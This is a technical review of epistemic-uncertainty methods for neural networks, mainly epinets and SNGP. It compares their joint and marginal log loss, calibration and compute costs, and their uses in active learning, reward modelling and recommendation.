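Marginal predictions make all four actions look equally good, so the choice is random and earns 0.5 on average. A joint prediction shows that one plus and one minus always cancel out, which guarantees a reward of 1. With τ labels (for even τ), the random choice earns 1 − 1/τ. With ten labels, it falls only 0.1 short of the guaranteed reward, so "no better than random" doesn't have to mean a large loss.

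The other theorem is a guarantee for good joint predictions. If $\hat a$ is now the best action according to a model's joint prediction $\hat P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(\hat a, y)] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a, y)] - \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)\bigr]}$$

P is the ideal Bayesian prediction from the same training data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the model's expected joint log loss minus that of P. A divergence of 0.02 guarantees a reward within 0.2 of the best possible. A divergence of 0.5 or more gives no useful guarantee, because rewards can't differ by more than 1 anyway. On real data, P is unknown, so the joint log loss can rank two models but can't measure how close either is to P.

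The guarantee also holds for τ = 1. For a decision that depends on a single label, a small marginal error is enough.

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested methods on decision problems in which an agent repeatedly chose one of 1,000 actions and saw only the reward for that action. At each step, the agent drew one plausible version of its model and took the action with the highest predicted reward under that version. Over 50,000 steps, the total reward lost correlated strongly with a method's joint error on the Testbed's prediction problems, but not significantly with its marginal error. The same kind of random network generated both the rewards and the prediction problems, which probably strengthened the correlation.

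### Dyadic sampling

Measuring joint log loss on random batches of test inputs fails when there are many possible inputs, because the labels in a batch are nearly independent. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Joint predictions help only if the same coin comes up more than once. With 1,000 coins and ten tosses of randomly chosen coins, that happens about 4% of the time. A model that treats every toss as an independent fair flip has a joint log loss of 6.93, and the ideal prediction improves on it by only about 0.003.

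The same problem appeared in logistic regression, a linear classifier. With five or more input features, always answering 0.5 gave less than twice the error of the ideal prediction, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

Dyadic sampling makes related inputs common by picking two random test inputs, called anchors, and drawing a batch of ten from them with replacement. A batch might contain six copies of one photograph and four of another. The score is the joint log loss of the ten labels, averaged over many pairs of anchors. In the logistic regression test, batches of ten were enough to identify the ideal prediction regardless of the number of features.

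One anchor wouldn't be enough, because a model that assumed all the coins shared a single unknown bias would get the best possible score on repeated tosses of one coin yet be useless for choosing between coins. Adding a second anchor penalises this false assumption. For Gaussian processes, pairs are in principle sufficient, because means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution. For other models, Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do very well on dyadic batches but very badly on large random ones.

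### Better joint scores with the same ECE

A better joint score does not imply a lower ECE, because ECE depends only on marginal predictions, and many different joint predictions have the same marginals. For example, the split and one-answer models have exactly the same ECE whatever people say about the drawing.

The Neural Testbed results show this in practice. In the table, "error" is the log loss minus that of someone who knows the true probabilities, and the joint error is for ten random inputs with two features each:

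| Method | ECE | Marginal error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain sampling of the weights | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Random priors cut the ensemble's joint error by a quarter without reducing its ECE or marginal error. The plain network had the lowest ECE, but the differences were small. The researchers tuned every method on a mixture of marginal and joint error, so a method tuned for ECE might have had a lower ECE.

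### Are joint scores the right test?

Dyadic batches contain exact copies, so a model could lower its joint log loss without getting any better at distinguishing images it classifies reliably from those it doesn't. For example, if a plain classifier gives the correct label of each anchor a probability of 0.6, its joint log loss for ten copies is 5.11. Adding a rule that identical images always get the same label reduces the loss to 1.02 if both anchors appear in the batch, without changing any marginal probability.

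Osband and colleagues concede that such a "cheating" agent is possible. Their augmented version of dyadic sampling crops and flips each copy at random, so the copies need not be identical. With this version, every method's loss on ImageNet rose, but the ranking of the plain network, ensemble and epinet stayed the same. The random changes rule out a simple check for identical pixels, but the batches still test only whether a model links different views of one photograph, not whether it links two photographs of the same unfamiliar breed.

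A related problem is that an image benchmark normally records one label per photograph, and dyadic sampling repeats that label for every copy. If the rabbit-or-duck drawing were in the test set, all its copies would have the same label and the one-answer model would score better, even if people disagreed about what it showed. The score therefore favours treating uncertainty as epistemic. This matters less if nearly all the images are unambiguous, as Osband and colleagues assume for the standard benchmarks. The Neural Testbed avoids the problem by drawing a new label for each copy.

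Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had raised a broader objection in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. In their regression experiments, marginal predictions almost entirely determined joint log-likelihood, and the points in random batches were nearly uncorrelated. They proposed giving every model the same means and variances, taken from a reference model, so that only the predicted correlations could affect the score. They also built batches from the most strongly correlated inputs. Dropout scored well on marginal predictions but worst overall on correlations.

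The Neural Testbed partly answers this objection, since methods with almost equal marginal errors had very different joint errors. Dyadic sampling addresses the problem of uncorrelated batches. But neither holds the marginal predictions fixed, so better classification or a better temperature can still improve a joint score.

Changing the temperature can nearly halve the joint log loss without adding any information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose half of an epinet's index values give "rabbit" a two-class logit of 1 and the other half give it −1. The joint log loss for ten rabbits is 3.83. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 2 and −2 and lowers the loss to 1.96, while the marginal probability stays at 0.5.

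Osband and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning the competing methods for joint log loss, provided that their marginal log loss didn't get worse. They gave SNGP an extra temperature, which significantly improved its joint score. But a single temperature changes the average logits and the disagreement around them together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, separate the two for ensembles:

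$$z_m' = \frac{\bar z + c_2\,(z_m - \bar z)}{c_1}$$

Here $z_m$ is the logits of member m and $\bar z$ is their average over members. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ changes only the disagreement between members. Both constants are fitted by minimising marginal log loss on held-out data. On text classification, five networks tuned this way sometimes beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50. One could apply the same formula to an epinet's index draws, and a comparison that tuned both constants for every method would show more clearly which method's disagreement is most informative.

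Even a perfect joint score may be irrelevant to a classifier that makes one decision per input. Wen and colleagues accept that marginal predictions are enough for some applications. For Kirsch and colleagues, the right measure depends on whether the model keeps learning, with marginal log loss suited to a model that stays fixed after deployment and joint log loss to one that updates on new labels. Later work mostly uses dyadic sampling for models that help to collect data. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses batches of ten to assess uncertainty estimates, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applies the method to predictions of people's preferences.

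Kirsch and colleagues also doubt that dyadic sampling is a demanding enough test of learning, because it amounts to updating on only two fixed examples. They tried something harder with MC dropout on handwritten digits. Instead of retraining on five new labelled images, they gave more weight to the dropout samples that had predicted the new labels well. If the joint predictions were good, this would work about as well as retraining:

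| New images | Change in accuracy, reweighting | Change in accuracy, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |

Reweighting did worse than ignoring the informative images. The experiment is weak evidence about epinets because it used only dropout, whose joint predictions were barely better than a plain network's on the Neural Testbed. The same test would be a useful check on an epinet, since repeated images and fixed labels couldn't inflate the result.

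## Epinet results on images, language models and shifted data

In experiments at DeepMind, Osband and colleagues found that an epinet greatly improved a network's joint predictions but barely changed its predictions for single inputs. They published their scores as plots and did not report ECE, so their experiments mostly give rankings. The evidence on calibration comes from later work.

### The Neural Testbed

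Osband and colleagues first tested the epinet on 180 problems from the Neural Testbed. The problems had 2, 10 or 100 input features, 1 to 1,000 training examples per feature, and one of three levels of label noise. The backbone was a small network with two hidden layers.

After tuning, every method predicted single labels about equally well. On joint predictions, the epinet did much better than an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks, although the full epinet model was less than twice the size of one of those networks. An ensemble whose members have random priors, as the epinet does, is a closer rival, but the researchers still consider their result compelling against it.

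The Testbed offers more favourable conditions than most real tasks. The random networks that generated the data had the same shape as the backbone, so every method started with a suitable architecture. The researchers also adjusted the epinet's prior scale and weight penalty to the problem's noise level, which nobody knows in advance with real data.

### Frozen networks on CIFAR and ImageNet

For the image experiments, the researchers trained ResNets (residual networks) of several depths, froze each one and trained an epinet on top of it. They compared the results with ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 separately trained networks of the smallest depth:

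| Dataset | Layers in the frozen backbones | Ensemble members | Index dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 18, 32, 44, 56, 110 | 18-layer ResNets | 20 |
| ImageNet | 50, 101, 152, 200 | 50-layer ResNets | 30 |

On all three datasets, the epinet had a far lower joint log loss than even very large ensembles. Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) say in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* that the epinet cut the plain ResNet's joint log loss by more than half.

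Osband and colleagues found that classification error and marginal log loss were about the same with and without the epinet, for anything from 10 to 3,000 random index draws. A likely reason is that the epinet gets most of its information from the backbone's last features, which are already used to classify the image. A deeper ResNet improved single predictions on ImageNet more than an ensemble of the same total size.

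Tuning the temperature can also lower a joint score. On ImageNet, the ResNets, ensembles and epinets all had tuned temperatures. The CIFAR experiments gave the same ranking without tuning, so temperature can't fully explain the epinet's lead.

The random priors may explain more of the epinet's advantage. The image ensembles had no priors, and adding them to an ensemble on the Neural Testbed had cut its joint error by a quarter. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues did not test an ensemble with priors, or a set of small output heads with priors on the same frozen backbone. Their results show that an epinet beats an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks on this score, but not how much its architecture contributes.

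### SNGP and other single models on ImageNet

The researchers also compared the epinet with four other single-model methods: SNGP, dropout, MIMO (multi-input multi-output) and a heteroscedastic model. MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once, so that different parts of it act like separate ensemble members. The heteroscedastic model predicts how much label noise each image has.

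The implementations came from Uncertainty Baselines, an open-source collection whose contributors include several of SNGP's designers. Even after the researchers tuned these methods for joint log loss, the epinet had the best score by a wide margin.

SNGP had a worse joint log loss than an ensemble of ten, even after the researchers added a temperature that rescaled each random draw of the logits. Its accuracy also appeared to be significantly lower than the other methods'. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SNGP's accuracy on ImageNet had been within 0.1 percentage points of a plain ResNet's, so either this SNGP trained less well or the networks it was compared with were better.

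The test may also put SNGP at a disadvantage. The batches contain ordinary ImageNet photographs, and SNGP's variance is low for inputs that resemble the training data. Its random draws should therefore mostly agree on these photographs, including many that it classifies wrongly. An epinet's prior can make the logits vary widely between draws even for familiar images, which affects the probabilities most where the network is unsure of the class.

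Dropout noticeably improved joint log loss over a plain network, but it needed ten passes and did worse than an ensemble that used similar computation. MIMO improved marginal predictions, and its joint predictions were no better than expected from that improvement alone.

The heteroscedastic model came close to the 100-member ensemble, which is odd for a model of label noise. If it drew fresh noise for every label, its joint prediction would be the product of its marginal predictions. The evaluation presumably used one draw for a whole batch, so all copies of an image received the same noise and tended to get the same label. Osband and colleagues note that one can write this model as a kind of epinet. Its result suggests that a good joint score depends partly on how the evaluation reuses random draws and doesn't by itself show that a model has separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

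This appears to be the only direct comparison between an epinet and an SNGP that trained successfully, and the epinet's designers ran it. It covers accuracy and log loss, so it doesn't show which method is better calibrated or better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibration on shifted images

Lu and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, did measure ECE. They took the trained ImageNet networks and tested them on photographs that differ from the training data, alongside ensembles of up to 30 members. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool a 50-layer ResNet. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The ECE values appear only in plots, but the text describes how the methods compared:

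| Measure | Epinet compared with its backbone | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ImageNet-A | Lower | Smaller improvement than the epinet's at equal total size |
| ECE, ImageNet-C | Slightly lower | Worse as members were added |
| Marginal log loss, ImageNet-A | Slightly lower | No advantage at equal total size |
| Marginal log loss, ImageNet-C | No better | Better with more members, but a deeper ResNet gained more |
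| Joint log loss, both | Far lower | Much worse than the epinet |

The epinet remained badly calibrated on ImageNet-A. The models' average confidence was between 34% and 42%, while the epinet's accuracy was below 10%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the epinet's ECE must have been at least 0.24. However, every model gave a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images, and the epinet did so less often than its backbone. The ensembles did so least often, although they were also the least accurate.

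ImageNet-A puts these ensembles at a disadvantage. Different 50-layer ResNets are likely to misclassify the same images, and every ensemble member was a 50-layer ResNet, while the epinets had backbones with up to 200 layers. Adding members did not raise the ensemble's accuracy.

On ImageNet-C, the ensembles' ECE probably rises because they are underconfident, as with the SNGP ensembles on ImageNet. The temperature fitted to the ensembles on ordinary ImageNet was below 1, which raises confidence. Applying it to ImageNet-C improved the ECE of ensembles with more than three members. Fitting this one parameter may therefore remove part of the epinet's ECE advantage over large ensembles.

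The temperatures that worked best on ordinary ImageNet made results worse for the ResNets and epinets on ImageNet-C, and for every model on ImageNet-A. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data resembles the data the network will later be used on, and adding an epinet doesn't remove that assumption.

All the models became less confident as the corruption grew more severe, even though none had trained on corrupted images. ImageNet-O contains images from outside the training classes, and the epinet had detected them little better than chance. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident on these images than on familiar ones.

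Lu and colleagues evaluated existing networks without retraining them, so the slight improvement in ECE on ImageNet-C could disappear with different random starting weights. They describe the epinet's gains on these datasets as small compared with the problems that remain.

### An independent calibration test

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering 2024 to 2026, found only one outside comparison that reports calibration figures for an epinet. The searches did not cover the wider web, so others may exist, but the evidence is limited. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The paper's own method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained network's weights fixed and trains small additions to its attention layers. Each ensemble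 member has its own additions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 0.370 |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 | 1.016 | 0.323 |
| MC dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 | 1.138 | 0.336 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 73.4% | 0.093 | 0.978 | 0.376 |
| Ensemble of 16 networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 0.284 |
| SNGP | 32.2% | 0.072 | 2.744 | 0.817 |
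| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 0.286 |
| LoRA ensemble of 16 | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 0.253 |

The epinet reduced the single network's ECE by about 12%. It nearly matched the full ensemble in accuracy but had a higher ECE and a much higher log loss. The last-layer ensemble, which shares one backbone among several output layers, had a lower ECE than the epinet and a slightly lower log loss, but it was six percentage points less accurate.

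The training method mattered more than any of these differences. A single network with LoRA and no special mechanism for uncertainty was about as accurate as the epinet, and its ECE was roughly a ninth of the epinet's.

The comparison does not include a temperature-scaled version of the single network. An ECE of 0.145 is high enough that fitting one temperature could plausibly have reduced it more than the epinet did. Guo and colleagues reduced a similar error on CIFAR-100 by more than 90% this way, and Mühlematter and colleagues report near-perfect calibration after temperature-scaling their own ensemble.

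The backbone also trained with the epinet, whereas DeepMind had kept it frozen. This probably explains why accuracy rose by three percentage points, when DeepMind's epinets had left it unchanged. The test therefore provides evidence about epinets as an alternative to ensembles, but it doesn't replicate the ImageNet results.

SNGP failed to train properly, so its results are weak evidence of how it compares with other methods, even though its ECE was lower than the epinet's. Mühlematter and colleagues point out that attention violates SNGP's theoretical assumptions. That can't fully explain the failure, since Mahfoozi and colleagues trained small SNGP transformers that were more accurate than plain ones.

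Broader comparisons often leave out epinets. For example, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) covers last-layer Laplace, deep ensembles, dropout and DDU on ten image datasets, but not epinets. The searches found no comparison of an epinet's calibration with that of last-layer Laplace or a temperature-scaled network.

### Choosing training examples for BERT

Most of the work with language models uses epistemic uncertainty to decide which data to collect. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, added an epinet to BERT and used it for active learning. One of their selection rules gives each example a score for how much the predicted probabilities vary with the index z:

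$$g(x) = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\bigl(p(c \mid x, z) - p(c \mid x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here c is the class, and p(c | x) is the average probability over z. With two classes, a sentence scores 0.32 if half the index values give the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. If every index value gives 0.5, the average prediction is the same but the score is zero.

At each training step, the model scored 40 candidate examples and trained on the four with the highest scores. The experiments covered eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. The baseline was a BERT model trained on random examples, with its settings tuned separately for each amount of data. On average, the epinet matched the baseline's full-data performance with half the labels.

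Dropout and ensembles also saved a substantial number of labels, though they required more computation. Selecting examples by the average prediction alone did worse. On MNLI, the largest task, a plain BERT that did this never reached the baseline.

The gain came mainly from choosing better data. An epinet trained in the ordinary way on MNLI was no more accurate than plain BERT, and one trained on randomly chosen examples did worse than the baseline on many tasks. The researchers measured accuracy and the number of labels, not calibration, so halving the labels doesn't imply that the predicted probabilities became more reliable.

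Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, independently tried a similar approach on Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. Combining active learning with other techniques improved the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by up to four points. The epinet contributed little in the one experiment that isolated it, scoring 91.14 on Turkish with 97.5% of the data, compared with 91.06 for ordinary training. Grouping similar examples and sampling from each group scored 91.85.

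That experiment isn't a strong test of the epinet, however, because it changed one component at a time and otherwise selected examples by the entropy of the average prediction, which ignores how predictions vary with the index. Still, Kubík and colleagues found only very small differences between most selection rules on Icelandic, so their results offer little support for the claim that epistemic uncertainty is the key ingredient.

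### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers often improve a chatbot by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rewards. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* studies which pairs of answers are worth showing.

The reward model in this 2024 study was an epistemic neural network but not an epinet. It had ten small output heads on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small language model, and the index specified which head to use. For each question, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers. The system then picked two heads at random and took each one's top-rated answer. If the two answers were the same, it picked again until they differed. This method, double Thompson sampling, concentrates on answers that might be the best.

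It matched the performance of 30,000 comparisons between randomly generated answers with about a tenth as many. It also clearly beat the best method without uncertainty estimates. A third method, which selected the pair on which the heads disagreed most, worked well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept choosing answers already known to be poor.

The reward model's marginal log loss was about the same as a single head's, but its joint log loss was much better. The saving in data therefore didn't require better probabilities for individual comparisons. This result is good evidence that joint predictions matter for collecting data, but it doesn't show that an epinet would do better than ten simple heads.

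*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. It used 100 heads, each with a fixed random prior, which together added less than 5% to the parameter count. This design is again closer to an ensemble with priors than to an epinet. For each question, the system generated 16 answers and requested a comparison of the pair whose predicted winner varied most between heads.

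With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new system matched a conventional one that had used 200,000. Part of this tenfold gain came from online learning, which updates the chatbot and the reward model continually instead of collecting all the comparisons first. Online learning without the uncertainty estimates improved greatly on the conventional method, and adding the estimates improved the results further.

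Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. The projection depends on extending the conventional method's curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used. In both studies, a larger language model's reward model simulated the human choices, so the savings with real people could differ.

### Recommendations and other decisions

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that epistemic uncertainty helps when a model learns from its own decisions. In one task, content moderation, a language model decides whether to publish a comment. It receives a penalty if it publishes a toxic one, but learns nothing about comments it withholds. A model that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward can therefore keep repeating an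 early mistake.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the model and takes the action that is best under that version. It lost significantly less reward than the greedy policy whether it used an epinet, dropout or a Laplace approximation, so the benefit doesn't depend on the epinet in particular.

Recommendation systems face the same problem with new content, because they learn whether people like a video only by showing it. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* describes a five-day trial on Facebook's Reels video service, with about 12 million users in each group. The epinet influenced which videos the system retrieved as candidates. The trial concerned discovering new content, so it did not test calibration either.

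Other researchers have added epinets to scientific models. *E-PINNs* (2025) attaches one to a physics-informed network, which is trained to satisfy known physical equations. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one to guide a network that builds objects such as molecules step by step.

### An attempt to reduce false answers

Verma and colleagues tried to make a frozen seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 more truthful by adding an epinet. They built on DoLa, a method that favours words whose probability rises from the model's early layers to its late ones. The epinet added a correction to DoLa's logits. They tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, using two multiple-choice formats. MC1 has one correct option per question, and MC2 has several.

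| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With epinet, after 1 epoch | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With epinet, after 50 epochs | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With epinet, after 100 epochs | 0.273 | 0.385 |

The epinet made almost no difference after one epoch of training, and further training made the answers much worse. After 100 epochs, the model did worse on both formats than Llama-2 without DoLa or an epinet.

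Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, and the training details support that explanation. They trained the epinet, which had about 22 million parameters, on only 67,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 600 passages, and continued until the training loss settled below 0.1. A loss that low corresponds to a typical probability of at least 0.90 for the correct next token. Ordinary text isn't that predictable, so the epinet must have largely memorised the passages.

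More data might have prevented the damage, but the DeepMind results give little reason to expect an improvement on this test. The model chooses an answer using its average prediction, which an epinet barely changes. Disagreement between predictions at different index values might be more useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

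## What the two methods cost in compute, memory and accuracy

Many applications can't afford to run ten networks for every prediction, which is the main reason to consider SNGP or an epinet. SNGP usually needs a full training run of its own but should add little work afterwards. An epinet needs very little training on top of an existing network but adds work to every prediction. The table compares them with a plain 50-layer ResNet and an ensemble of ten such networks on ImageNet:

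| | Plain network | SNGP | Epinet | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One full run | One full run with the norm constraint | 9 epochs on a frozen network that took 90 | Ten full runs |
| Prediction | One pass | One pass plus a small output calculation | One pass plus up to 1,000 runs of a small network | Ten passes |
| Stored numbers | 26 million | About 28 million | 31 to 35 million | 256 million |
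| Extra settings to tune | None | Norm bound, kernel amplitude | Mainly the prior scale | None |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% | About the same as its backbone | 77.9% |

The accuracy percentages come from Liu and colleagues, and the epinet's training schedule comes from Osband and colleagues. The storage totals were calculated from the published layer sizes.

### SNGP's prediction time

In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured the time per prediction, in milliseconds:

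| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 5.20 | 6.20 | 17.36 |
| GP layer only | 5.58 | 6.82 | 18.93 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Ensemble of ten | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP took between a sixth and a fifth of the ensemble's time. It took 60% longer than the plain network on CIFAR-10, 33% longer on CIFAR-100 and 67% longer on CLINC, which is more than the "small overhead" the researchers describe.

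The GP layer adds too little arithmetic to explain the difference on its own. With one shared covariance matrix, it takes roughly 1.3 million multiplications per CIFAR image, compared with about 5 billion for the Wide ResNet in front of it. For BERT, the GP layer adds about 6 million multiplications to nearly 3 billion.

Spectral normalisation should add no computation at prediction time, because it changes the weights during training and the finished network can store the normalised weights. Yet normalisation alone added 7 milliseconds to BERT's prediction time, even though it affects only one dense layer there. The software may have repeated the normalisation for every prediction, and even small extra steps can have start-up delays on an accelerator chip.

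The measurements also vary for reasons unrelated to SNGP. The plain network took a third longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-100 version differs only in having 90 more output classes, which add 57,600 multiplications. The timings are therefore good evidence that SNGP is much faster than an ensemble, but weak evidence about its exact overhead. A carefully optimised version should run almost as fast as a plain network.

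These timings include ten random draws of the logits. The mean-field formula avoids the draws, and Liu and colleagues suggested it for applications where speed is critical, such as predicting clicks on online advertisements.

On a transformer, SNGP's extra work doesn't depend on the length of the text, because its single GP comes after the network has condensed the text into one list of features. Mahfoozi and colleagues instead put a GP inside the attention layers to get an uncertainty for each token. Exact inference there inverts a matrix with one row per token, so the work grows with the cube of the text's length. For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a billion operations in each attention head. Their method uses random cosines and sines to make the growth linear. With 100 such features, the same text would need on the order of 10 million operations.

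### SNGP's memory

SNGP's covariance matrix has one row and one column for each of the model's 1,024 cosine features, so it takes up 4.2 MB at four bytes per entry. A separate matrix for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 4.2 GB, about half the memory of each processor core that Liu and colleagues used for training.

Using a separate matrix for each class is itself a simplification, because the exact Laplace calculation also includes correlations between the output weights of different classes. The full covariance is a single matrix with 1,024,000 rows, which would need about 4.2 TB. Liu and colleagues avoid storing either the separate matrices or the full covariance by using one shared matrix of 4.2 MB. Their BERT model has 2,048 cosine features, so its shared matrix takes up 17 MB, whereas separate matrices for the 150 services would need 2.5 GB.

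SNGP's output layer adds about 2.1 million numbers to a 50-layer ResNet, or 8% of the network. The ResNet produces 2,048 features and has about 2 million weights in its ordinary output layer. SNGP replaces these weights with 2.1 million fixed random weights, 1 million trained weights and 1 million covariance entries.

### Counting the epinet's parameters

The ImageNet epinet takes the same 2,048 features, and its size follows from its 30-dimensional index and 50 hidden units:

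| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | (2,048 + 30) × 50 + 50 | 103,950 |
| Output layer | 50 × 30,000 + 30,000 | 1,530,000 |
| **Learnable total** | | **1,633,950** |
| Fixed copy in the prior | Same architecture | 1,633,950 |
| 30 fixed convolutional networks | 78,000 to 206,000 each | 2.3 to 6.2 million |

The range for the convolutional networks assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels and covers the two usual ways of handling the image's edges.

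The epinet's trainable part is only 6% of the size of the ResNet, but the whole epinet adds 22% to 37%. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' statement that the complete model is smaller than two ensemble members. The fixed weights are random, so a program can regenerate them from a seed instead of storing them on disk, but they still occupy memory while the model runs.

Most of the learnable parameters are in the output layer, whose size is proportional to both the number of classes and the index dimension. Language models treat every token in their vocabulary as a class, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same design would need about 49 million parameters for its output layer.

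### How many index draws to use

Each draw of the epinet's index runs both the learnable network and its fixed copy, which takes about 3 million multiplications. 1,000 draws therefore take about 3 billion, compared with about 4 billion for a single pass through a 50-layer ResNet.

Osband and colleagues write that the epinet's compute with 1,000 draws is "less than 50% of the total network". By the count above, this is true of the 50-layer model only if the total includes the epinet. The epinet accounts for about 44% of the combined compute, so it adds nearly 80% to the backbone's. The increase is smaller for deeper backbones and is less than 30% for the 152-layer ResNet.

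The extra operations don't necessarily take extra time, because the draws are independent and a large accelerator can often process them in parallel. But running them in parallel uses more working memory. Each draw produces a matrix of 30,000 numbers, so storing the matrices from 1,000 simultaneous draws takes 120 MB per image for the learnable network alone, though some software may avoid storing them.

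More draws do not help an application that needs only class probabilities for single inputs. For joint log loss, Osband and colleagues found that even a few draws improved on the ResNet, and that the score kept improving beyond 1,000 draws.

Joint predictions need more draws because a few index values can contribute most of the joint probability. Suppose that 1% of index values give a batch of ten labels a joint probability of 0.5 and the rest give it 0.001. The true average is 0.006, which corresponds to a log loss of 5.12. Ten draws miss the important 1% nine times out of ten, and the estimated probability is then far too low. The expected scores in this invented case are:

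| Draws | Expected joint log loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.53 |
| 100 | 5.58 |
| 1,000 | 5.15 |
| No limit | 5.12 |

Every row uses the same underlying model, so part of an improvement in joint score can come from more accurate averaging over draws. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore report the number of draws as well as the score.

### Training and tuning

Each SNGP training step takes only slightly more compute than an ordinary one. One round of power iteration takes two multiplications for each weight matrix, while ordinary training takes about three per example, one forward and two backward. With the 32 examples per processor core that Liu and colleagues used, power iteration adds 2 multiplications to 96 for a dense layer, or about 2%. The covariance calculation adds even less.

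SNGP can also need a different number of training steps. On CIFAR, Liu and colleagues found that it did better with 250 epochs than with the usual 200, which is 25% more training. On CLINC, it needed less training than the original BERT schedule.

A network that is already trained may need to be trained again, because spectral normalisation has to constrain the backbone during training. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with the constraint takes less compute, but the SNGP that Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet did worse than the plain network. Their software library can convert an existing model's code automatically, which saves programming, but the converted model still has to be trained.

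Liu and colleagues say that it is enough to tune two settings for a new dataset, the norm bound c and the kernel amplitude. Each value of c requires its own training run, so trying five values takes half as much computation as training an ensemble of ten. Their value of 6 is a reasonable starting point for image networks similar to theirs. Tuning the amplitude takes little compute if it is used only to rescale the variances after training. Using a moving average for the covariance adds two more settings.

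The epinet takes much less compute to add to an existing network. Osband and colleagues trained it for 9 epochs, compared with 90 for the ResNet, using the same hardware and batch size. The frozen ResNet runs only its forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of a full training step. Adding an epinet therefore takes about 3% of the computation used to train the ResNet, and ten trial runs with different settings would take about a third.

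The prior scale, the epinet's most sensitive setting, can't be changed without retraining. Each trial takes little compute if only the epinet is trained, but more if the backbone is trained with it. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 for both parts of the prior worked well.

### The cheaper alternatives

Temperature scaling adds almost no compute, since the fit is nearly instant and each prediction needs only one extra division per class. SNGP and the epinet both need more, so they are worth using only if they provide information that temperature scaling can't.

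Last-layer Laplace also works on a finished network. It needs one forward pass through the training data, followed by a matrix inversion. For a network trained for 90 epochs, the forward pass takes about 0.4% of the original training computation. As with SNGP, memory can be a problem when there are many classes. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the full covariance matrix would have about 2 million rows and need about 17 TB. Kronecker factorisation, a common shortcut, stores one matrix for the features and another for the classes, which together need about 21 MB.

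Last-layer Laplace should predict about as fast as SNGP, which makes it the more natural first choice for someone who can't retrain the network. SNGP's extra training is worthwhile only if the normalised backbone or the cosine features give noticeably better uncertainty estimates.

### Does SNGP lose accuracy?

In the 2022 experiments by Liu and colleagues, SNGP was about as accurate as a plain network or better:

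| Task | Plain | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
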